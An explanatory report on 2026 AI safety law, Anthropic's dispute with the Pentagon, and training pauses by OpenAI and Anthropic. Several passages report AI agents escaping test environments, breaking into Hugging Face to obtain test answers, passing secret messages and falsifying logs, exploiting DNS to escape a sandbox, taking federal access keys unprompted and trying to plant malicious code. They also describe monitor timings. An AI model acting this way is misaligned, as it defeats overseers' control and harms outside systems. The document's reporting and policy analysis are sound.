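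The European Union's AI Act gives developers less discretion. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Officials can also classify other models as systemic risks case by case, as Third Way, a Washington research group, explains. Developers of these models must test them, reduce their risks, secure them and report serious incidents.

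Developers can meet these duties in one way by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, which includes writing a safety framework. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused, but the duties bind all five. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission's power to fine them began in August 2026. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of $20 billion could owe $600 million in Europe, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

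### Keeping a promise or deleting it

A fine makes breaking a promise more expensive, but it also gives a developer more reason not to have a promise in place. Suppose, using invented numbers, that keeping a promise would cost a developer $4 million in delayed sales, while breaking it would cost $3.5 million in lost customers. Without a law, the developer breaks the promise. A $1 million fine raises the cost of breaking it to $4.5 million, so the developer keeps it. But if the developer can delete the promise in advance and lose only $1 million in goodwill, deleting it is the cheapest choice.

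SB 53 therefore works best for promises that are fairly cheap to keep or embarrassing to withdraw. Keeping a promise to halt a major model for months could cost a developer hundreds of millions of dollars, so a $1 million fine would hardly affect its decision. Lawyers for Canadian chemical companies had a similar worry about signing Responsible Care.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under the law came within six weeks of its taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said it was the first model to reach OpenAI's "High" threshold for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI's framework called for safeguards against the model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work, and that the company had released the model without those safeguards.

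*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI called its own wording "ambiguous". The company said it required the extra safeguards only when a model combined high cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had explained this in the safety report published with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI believed the model lacked such autonomy, but said it had no definitive test for it and relied on substitutes. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

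OpenAI's reply is a better defense to the charge of making a misleading statement than to the charge of failing to follow its framework. SB 53 excuses a misleading statement that was reasonable and made in good faith. It has no such exception for the second charge, which would depend on what the framework meant. No court has decided whether to read an unclear framework in favor of the company that wrote it. If courts do, companies will have a reason to write vague frameworks.

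OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by amending the sentence before the release. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, made the same point when he described the law's requirement as "just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating and has not announced any action over the model.

### What the dates of revisions can prove

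Anthropic dropped its promise to pause less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, as one would expect if the law gave companies an incentive to delete commitments. But people inside the company were discussing such a change by January 2025, eight months before Newsom signed the law, and OpenAI's clause about rivals also predates the law. A revision made before a law takes effect can't be a response to a law already in force, though the company may be preparing for one it expects. A revision made afterward may have other causes. Google DeepMind and Meta, for instance, had both a new law and Anthropic's example to consider when they revised their frameworks.

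The separate compliance documents are more suggestive, because a company that publishes one can keep its more ambitious promises in a voluntary policy, where breaking them is less likely to lead to a fine. Anthropic published its compliance document in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Nolan treats OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as the plan the law made binding, and three months after that dispute OpenAI published a separate document on its legal duties. The separation also has an innocent explanation, since the state's definition of catastrophe covers much smaller disasters than Anthropic's voluntary policy does.

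Keeping the two documents separate also weakens the case that Anthropic rewrote its voluntary policy to escape the law, because by February it already had another document for the state to enforce. Separation may not put the voluntary policy beyond the law's reach, however. SB 53 defines a framework by its content, as written protocols for managing catastrophic risk, so the attorney general could argue that a voluntary policy qualifies too. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies wherever a company makes them, including in a voluntary policy.

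### An attack the state did not have to hear about

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI models escaped from an internal test of their hacking ability. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, to get the answers to the test. About 700 agents took part. On August 10, an official from the Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

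*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why the law may not require a developer to report an incident. California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, in four categories, three of which require actual harm such as an injury. The fourth applies only if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, does so outside a test designed to provoke this, and thereby shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena thought the risk condition would be the hardest to satisfy, because nobody was hurt in the incident and the financial damage was limited.

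When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had hidden what they were doing. A report by METR and Redwood Research in late August found that the agents had left one another secret messages and falsified parts of their activity logs. These findings strengthen the evidence of deception but do not settle whether the risk of catastrophe had grown. A developer has to resolve such questions before it knows whether it must report, although reports are supposed to help officials answer them. Arnold and Llerena also warn that a company has a reason to do fewer formal risk assessments if only those assessments can trigger a duty to report and the law sets no minimum for them.

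On September 4, Scott Wiener and Alex Bores, who led the writing of the California and New York laws, joined an Illinois legislator in asking AI companies for a voluntary, industry-wide safety pact in addition to binding rules, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

The attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in August and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September. Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that Bonta sued on November 16 and called the attack "entirely foreseeable". The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading the public, breaking its internal policies and withholding information from investigators. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during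 testing.

The complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. Unfair competition law can cover conduct that violates another statute, so SB 53 may still be relevant. Under the two older laws, a court can order OpenAI to change how it tests its models, whereas SB 53 provides only for fines. A developer's legal minimum therefore includes general duties that long predate frontier models.

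### Why developers ask for laws

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. A month after the Hugging Face attack, it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to meet stricter cybersecurity rules throughout development. OpenAI said its own new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Since it already had these safeguards, it would gain if competitors had to adopt similar ones, just as the DNA suppliers that already screened their orders would gain from a screening mandate.

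Darren Kimura, the head of an AI software company, warned that stricter rules could become a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller rivals, though he also thought the safeguards might be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI had made a similar argument against state rules the year before, when it said that large firms could absorb the costs but "early-stage teams often cannot". The stricter rules would give OpenAI little protection from smaller rivals as long as they kept SB 53's $500 million revenue test, because they would then fall mainly on OpenAI's largest competitors, which can afford them.

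In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a federal law requiring regular risk reports and independent evaluators, both of which went beyond what California and New York required. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the plan also included government authority to block risky models and a system for assigning evaluators, so that companies could not pick the most lenient ones. Under the proposal, Congress would override state laws only if the federal system was at least as strict.

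In October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. The bill would not have required evaluators to be licensed, and it would have let the government block a model only if it showed a court that a catastrophe was imminent. Safety advocates said it asked for less than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

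In November, Amodei proposed five elements for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside companies, speed limits on AI systems that build their own successors, and control over the pace of frontier development. Under the speed limits, a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic voluntarily began following parts of the plan, including by delaying training its next model. In an earlier essay, Amodei wrote that safety advocates had concentrated on transparency laws because little else was politically possible, and that such measures "are not enough".

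David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, called the November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The charge can mean that large companies want rules too expensive for newcomers, or that they want rules too lenient to constrain themselves. Exempting small developers addresses the first version. A speed limit also restrains the leader more than companies still catching up, so it would be an odd way for a leading company to protect its position. The leaked bill gives the second version more support, because its limits on government power would have benefited Anthropic along with everyone else. A stricter law would remedy that, but Sacks does not want one.

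### A minimum that arrived without a law

In June 2026 Trump ordered officials to create a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order said it did not create a licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models by using export controls, which restrict what American companies may supply to foreigners. Anthropic restored the models on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

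Anthropic's 19-day withdrawal was a heavier burden than anything SB 53 could impose, although no legislature had voted on a rule for releasing models. It also applied to only one company, whereas the laws that developers were requesting would bind their rivals too. The withdrawal was compliance, since the government compelled it. OpenAI's limited release is harder to classify, because the company agreed to a request but had just seen the government force Anthropic's withdrawal.

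Developers can read SB 53 and plan for it, but in early November the Trump administration was still refusing to release information about its AI testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. As long as the framework's terms are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether a company that holds back a model is doing more than the law requires or complying with a requirement they have not seen.

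## Anthropic's refusal of "any lawful use" by the Pentagon

Less than four months before the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, the Pentagon punished the company for being too restrictive. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for anything the law allowed, but Anthropic would not permit two of those uses. The pressure on companies to abandon voluntary restraint usually comes from competitors, but in this case it came from a customer that could also use the powers of the state.

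### The two limits

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic gave military users looser terms than it gave the public, allowing offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. Neither side disputed this history, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

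Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of stopping a prohibited use, so it depended on the department to keep to the limits in their agreement.

In fall 2025 the two sides began discussing wider use of Claude, and officials told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his staff to put similar wording into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept these two.

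Anthropic's reasons for the two limits differed. Amodei told the department that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. That objection could disappear as models improve. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, an objection that better models would strengthen. For example, an agency can buy location and browsing records from data brokers, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of someone's life.

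### The deadline and the punishment

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, the same day Anthropic removed the promise to pause from its scaling policy. He called the company's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense requires. Lin later noted that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential to national security.

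Amodei publicly refused on February 26, saying Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide that kind of access. He had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military.

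The law Hegseth cited allows the defense secretary to keep a supplier out of sensitive national security systems if an "adversary" might sabotage them. It does not mention cutting off a company's other customers. Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. The next day Emil Michael, the official who had written the risk assessment behind it, emailed Amodei a new draft contract and told him "we are very close here".

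### What rivals agreed to

OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's punishment, Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. By June the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to replace Claude in classified systems, according to *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (Tech Times, 2026). Hegseth's January order applied to every AI contract, so all three companies have presumably accepted "any lawful use" or something close to it.

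OpenAI said its models would not conduct mass domestic surveillance, direct autonomous weapons or make high-stakes decisions that require a person's approval. The first two limits resemble Anthropic's, but the contract wording OpenAI published allowed all lawful purposes and tied the limits to existing rules. It prohibited the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy already required human control. The Pentagon's directive on such weapons calls for appropriate human judgment over the use of force but does not ban the weapons, and the department can rewrite it. After criticism, OpenAI added a clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, but that clause also referred to existing law.

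OpenAI's limits mostly restate the legal minimum. They may still have some value, because an illegal use would also break the contract, and OpenAI said the contract would hold the Pentagon to the rules in force when it was signed, even if officials later loosened them. The company also said it would run its own safety software. In an internal memo that leaked in March, Amodei called this software "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge, having just lost the business to OpenAI. Unlike Anthropic's limits, which would have ruled out some lawful conduct, OpenAI's published wording does not clearly rule out any.

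### Two courts, two results

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9, because the Pentagon had relied on two laws.

| | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252 of the code on the armed forces | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| First ruling | Suspended the government's measures, March 26 | Declined to suspend the designation, April 8 |
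| Main ruling | For Anthropic on most claims, August 27 | Against Anthropic, 2–1, September 25 |
| Next step | Permanent order blocking the measures | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, October 13 |

In California, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Anthropic could not reach or shut down a model after delivering it. The government's remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic not to tamper with a future version. Lin ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it a chance to respond and exceeded its authority under procurement law. She rejected a separate claim that Trump had overstepped his constitutional powers and ruled in favor of several agencies that had taken no final action. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026)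 notes that her final order leaves the department free to choose another supplier.

The Washington judges were much more deferential. In April they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchases during an armed conflict. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority held in September that Hegseth had stayed within the 2018 law and the Constitution, because weighing the risks of a new technology was his responsibility. The full court had not decided whether to rehear the case by November 20, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it probably would.

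The Pentagon may therefore exclude Claude from its own supply chain under the 2018 law, but Lin's order blocks the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors' unrelated business. Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* reported that Michael said after Lin's ruling that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk". He could say this because the other designation was still in force.

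The rulings also have different implications for other companies. Lin found that the government punished Anthropic mainly for airing the dispute, which suggests that a supplier could refuse quietly and lose only the sale. The headline of Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), published on the day of the appeals ruling, attributes the designation to the refused contract terms, not to speech. If that is right, a company's restraint can count as a security risk even if it refuses quietly. CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, criticizes the ruling in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) for leaving contractors less certain of what counts as a risk.

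### What the refusal cost and what it gained

The agreement at stake was worth at most $100 million a year on average. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least 20 times as much. It also expected to lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and other customers connected to the department. Most of the threatened loss therefore came from the punishment rather than the lost sale. These were the company's own forecasts, made to win a case, though the government did not rebut them.

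The confirmed losses are smaller. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about being associated with it. Clearinghouse states that the Pentagon canceled its contracts with the company, but the government told Lin that it had not yet terminated Anthropic's federal contracts. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported in September that the department had nearly finished replacing Claude in classified work. After the appeals ruling, lawyers quoted in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. If contractors did stop, the damage would extend beyond what the court had approved.

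The gains from the refusal are harder to measure. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store the day after the ban, but downloads of a free app bring in little money. The government pointed out in court that Anthropic's valuation had risen. Lin replied that this reflected her suspension of the measures. Rapid growth in the AI business would also explain much of the rise. No public figures seem to exist for customers or investment that the refusal attracted.

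Anthropic won support from people who could have stayed out of the dispute. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting it in their personal capacities, although their employers were competing for the same work. Former military leaders, 149 former judges and civil liberties groups also backed Anthropic. Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, and a group of Catholic theologians later urged the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. Such briefs reflect the views of organized groups and are a poor guide to public opinion.

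### Who should set the limits

The government's main argument is that Anthropic's unelected executives should not set limits on the armed forces, which are commanded by an elected president and bound by laws that Congress writes. Hegseth accused the executives of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", and Michael objected to terms that would constrain the department "beyond what is in the law".

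Michael was also concerned that a commander couldn't depend on a supplier answering the phone in the middle of an operation. He said that at a meeting in December, Anthropic had suggested that officials could call in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. He added that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to that use, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in military decisions beyond its two limits.

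Anthropic's supporters reply that a seller may set its terms, and a buyer who rejects them may go elsewhere. Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. On this view, his refusal did not take any decision away from elected officials, who remained free to conduct any lawful operation with another company's model.

This reply holds as long as the government has another supplier. If only one company made a model good enough for a task, or if every company refused the same use, their terms would work much like a veto. The Pentagon was not in that position because it had three other suppliers. The Defense Production Act also offers a way to deal with an indispensable supplier, though a court might have had to decide whether the act lets the government rewrite a company's terms of use. Hegseth threatened to invoke the act but never did.

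The Pentagon also writes some of the rules that determine what is lawful for it, so a supplier that accepts "any lawful use" accepts any future changes to those rules. Officials would answer that voters elected the administration to make such changes. That is a good reason for the military to follow its own rules, but it does not oblige a particular company to take part.

### Restraint under a penalty

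Anthropic was still fighting the designation in November 2026. It had kept both limits through an ultimatum, a presidential ban and a defeat in court, while its competitors took the business, and there is no sign that it had since dropped either one. Its promise to pause dangerous development never faced a comparable test. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's October petition, in which Anthropic argues that the appeals ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors.

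However, Lin suspended the broadest measures only 27 days after Trump and Hegseth announced them, so nobody knows whether Anthropic would have held out through a year of lost contractors. Anthropic was also unusually well placed to resist, because most of its revenue came from elsewhere and the government still wanted its products. In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, was starting to use Anthropic's Mythos model.

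The refusal did little to restrain the military, which could turn to models with weaker limits. It may have influenced which limits OpenAI announced, since two of the three concerned the same uses as Anthropic's, but OpenAI did not match Anthropic's terms.

A state penalty for restraint gives other developers less reason to hold back, just as a fine for pressing on would give them more. In the earlier game, joint restraint is worth 3 to each developer and pressing on alone is worth 2. A government penalty of 1.5 on restraint would reduce its value to 1.5, making pressing on the better choice even when the rival holds back. Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment. A small company that sells mainly to the military would have more to fear than Anthropic did, because it could run out of money before a court ruled.

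## Pauses and delays by AI developers in 2026

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about how a customer could use a model. AI developers have also delayed the training or release of models. In two early cases, a developer did this while its rivals continued.

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, but published only the smallest version because it feared that people would use the full one for fake news, spam and impersonation. Some researchers copied its caution. The Allen Institute for AI, for instance, at first shared the largest version of its own generator only with researchers who applied for it. But in August two recent graduates of Brown University published their own copy of the full GPT-2, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, and Salesforce and Google both published larger models that autumn. OpenAI released the full model in November and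 said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay may have prevented little harm. OpenAI gave up little by waiting, because it was not yet selling its models.

Anthropic gave up more with its first delay. It had a version of Claude in 2022 but held it back for about six months, partly to avoid speeding up the AI race. That November OpenAI released ChatGPT, which gained an estimated 100 million users in about two months. Google and Microsoft hurried out their own chatbots, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, on the same day that OpenAI released GPT-4. Anthropic had not announced the delay at the time, so its rivals could not have reciprocated.

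In 2026 both companies held back again, this time mostly in public.

| | What prompted it | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, from April | Choice | General release of Claude Mythos Preview | Training, and access for selected organizations |
| OpenAI, July and August | An incident and a framework rule | Some training and many research jobs | Smaller training runs and public products |
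| OpenAI, late September to October 1 | An incident | Training and testing of its latest models | ChatGPT and outside developers' access to models |
| Anthropic, November to January | Choice, by its own account | Initial training of its next model | Other research and existing products |

### The restricted release of Mythos

Anthropic decided in April that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for a general release. It gave access to about a dozen large companies and some 40 other organizations that maintain important software, so they could fix flaws before attackers found them. Google and Microsoft, which sell competing models, were among the first partners. Anthropic gave up sales to the public and promised participants up to $100 million in free use.

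Outsiders can easily check whether a developer is withholding a model from sale, but not whether it has stopped a training run.

OpenAI soon did something similar, and by August, Axios reported, both OpenAI and Anthropic were releasing some models to selected partners first. This is the year's closest example of reciprocity, but OpenAI may not have been responding to Anthropic's example. Its own models were also becoming better at hacking, and the government had asked it to limit at least one release.

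### OpenAI's first pause

In July, immediately after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. The break-in gave the company a reason to fix its research environments. On August 7 it announced that it would also slow work on Astra, a model that might have reached the Critical threshold in the company's Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required the slowdown. Astra had not yet caused any trouble, and OpenAI said it had played no part in the Hugging Face attack.

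The best-known part of this pause was a two-week halt to reinforcement learning on the latest models that OpenAI intended to release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for doing well. When OpenAI described the halt on August 18, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company was carrying out smaller runs, partly to find out whether the large one would be safe.

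OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the cost of the computing it monitored, but did not say what the pause cost. If the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Since the alert may take up to 30 minutes, a real breach could continue for about an hour after the monitors detect it.

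The pause did no obvious commercial damage. OpenAI had launched Astra by early September, and demand was so strong that the company temporarily closed its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan to new subscribers, according to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026).

### The second pause

北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) describes the next incident, on September 20, which involved an agent working on a search task inside a closed training environment. After failing to reach a search engine directly, the agent exploited weak filtering of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, to contact a public chatbot outside. OpenAI's monitors raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI abandoned the training run, even though the run had already penalized the model for such escapes.

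OpenAI announced this pause on September 25, five days after the incident. It was broader than the first, covering training, evaluation and any use of tools by the latest models in research, but ChatGPT kept running. A few hours earlier, the company had disclosed that it was reviewing how its agents had behaved on federal websites over the summer. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that agents found keys giving access to Department of Education data, though they gathered only public information. Others copied public material from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere without being told to.

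OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and it resumed on October 1. Three days earlier, it had also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

OpenAI set the condition for resuming and decided when it had met it. The company was the public's only source for what had stopped and when. Outsiders could confirm that something had gone wrong, because federal agencies had received warnings and METR and Redwood Research had examined the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI therefore probably did not pause just for show. But this outside knowledge also makes the pauses less impressive as voluntary restraint. California's attorney general opened his investigation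 in August, and a company that kept running agents in an environment it knew was leaky would have struggled to show a court that it was taking reasonable care.

OpenAI has since made stopping easier. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that the company now trains its frontier models without an internet connection and can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI expects to pause again as new problems emerge. Short halts may become routine, and outsiders would then learn less from each announcement about how worried the company is.

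### Anthropic's six weeks

In August Anthropic said it did not need a pause like OpenAI's, because its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require one. But besides the escapes that Anthropic itself had disclosed, Britain's AI Security Institute had recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during hacking tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The actions, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5, included attempts to insert malicious code into an open-source project. According to 北京商报, which names no source for this, Anthropic did pause nonessential training and moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work.

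On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large collection of text and other data. The company wanted time to protect its model weights from theft and to improve the model's alignment, or how well its behavior fits its developers' intentions. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if progress on safety was too slow.

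Anthropic also promised an experiment in which it will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using that model for research on making future models more capable, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Its researchers can still use older models for that work.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors do not seem to have been alarmed. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, less than two weeks after the company was listed on the stock market. Share prices move for many reasons, but if the delay had caused a heavy and obvious loss, the price would probably have fallen.

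Outsiders cannot easily confirm the delay. One reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked how anyone could tell it from the normal gap between training runs. A company that has just finished pretraining a model might spend the next six weeks on the later stages of that model's training anyway. Another reader replied that an employee would expose a fake delay.

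Outside evaluators, whom Anthropic has begun giving access similar to its employees', could provide a better check by comparing the original training schedule with how the company actually used its computers. In a comparable review, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, then estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

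### What the delay does to the timetable

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much Anthropic's decisions would delay dangerous AI. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that, in the group's model, delaying one pretraining run by six weeks postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks.

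The estimate depends heavily on Anthropic's research and development continuing during those six weeks, so that its staff can keep looking for better training methods and use them when pretraining begins in January. Halting research as well would have a larger effect. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low, and a median gives little information about the range of possible outcomes.

The 14-day wait could matter more, because it would apply again to each new frontier model. Lifland projects that keeping it in place throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026) calculate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. The figures differ partly because they refer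 to different milestones. Both come from the AI Futures Project's modeling, so they do not confirm each other.

The mathematician Olle Häggström reached a higher figure with simpler arithmetic. He supposed that only six more generations of Claude remain before a point of no return. If all progress stopped during each 14-day wait, the total delay would be 6 × 14 = 84 days. But Gould and Bostock explain that progress would continue, because researchers would keep working with the best model already in use, which would be only slightly worse than the new one.

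Amodei and Lifland can both be right about the six-week delay because they are measuring different things. The delay could erase much of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI while barely changing when somebody builds a dangerous model. It would hardly be worthwhile if the only aim were to postpone dangerous capabilities, but Anthropic also wanted to make its weights harder to steal, and the estimate does not include the value of that.

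### What rivals said and did

Altman told OpenAI's staff in September that he was considering a voluntary pause coordinated with other laboratories, though Siddiqui notes that agreement might be difficult. Amodei published his first call for a slowdown on September 12. By that night the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly supported it, according to Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*. Jensen Huang of Nvidia had already opposed a slowdown, and Parekh reports that the US and Chinese governments both declined the proposal.

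The companies that endorsed a slowdown did not slow their releases. Google released four models in the seven weeks to November 18, as Artificial Analysis noted that month in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*. Meta introduced its most capable models on October 12, less than two weeks after OpenAI's second pause ended. In November Musk predicted that xAI's next major model would overtake Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 within two or three months. The models released that autumn may have finished training before the companies endorsed a slowdown, so the releases do not prove that training continued at full speed. But there is no sign that Google, Meta, xAI or any leading Chinese developer publicly announced a training halt like OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

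The US government offered the companies no help in coordinating. In September, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to share information about the dangers of AI, but Trump told reporters afterward that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

OpenAI and Anthropic may still have made restraint easier for each other without any agreement. One of StanislavKrym's readers pointed out that safety problems had already cost OpenAI roughly as much time as Anthropic was now giving up. If so, Anthropic could delay its next model in November without relying on OpenAI's goodwill, and without falling further behind its closest competitor than it had been in the summer.

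### Amodei's "Race to the Top"

Amodei hopes that rivals will copy good practice because doing so benefits them. He calls this a Race to the Top and distinguishes it from rushing to finish a safe AI before somebody else finishes an unsafe one. He thinks that job candidates, and sometimes customers and journalists, put pressure on companies to follow good practice. He also counts on competitors adopting the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes.

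Outside evaluation is his best recent example. In September, Anthropic promised to let evaluators in, and before the end of the month six companies had signed the White House accord, which included outside checks. Yet Zuckerberg drafted the accord and Trump hosted the signing, so recruitment can hardly be the main explanation.

The pauses fit the theory less well. OpenAI would be the follower in Amodei's account, but it publicly halted frontier training before Anthropic did, because its own agents had caused trouble. Employees may still have had some influence. Siddiqui reports that OpenAI became more cautious after resignations and public warnings by former researchers. Any influence they had came from leaving the company rather than from choosing a more careful employer.

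Mowshowitz questions the evidence from hiring because candidates who want a job at Anthropic know that it looks for people who share its values, which gives them a reason to praise its safety practices whatever they think. A competitor that hears this praise may overestimate how much the practices matter to recruits. That mistake would help safety while it lasted, but it would be a fragile basis for restraint.

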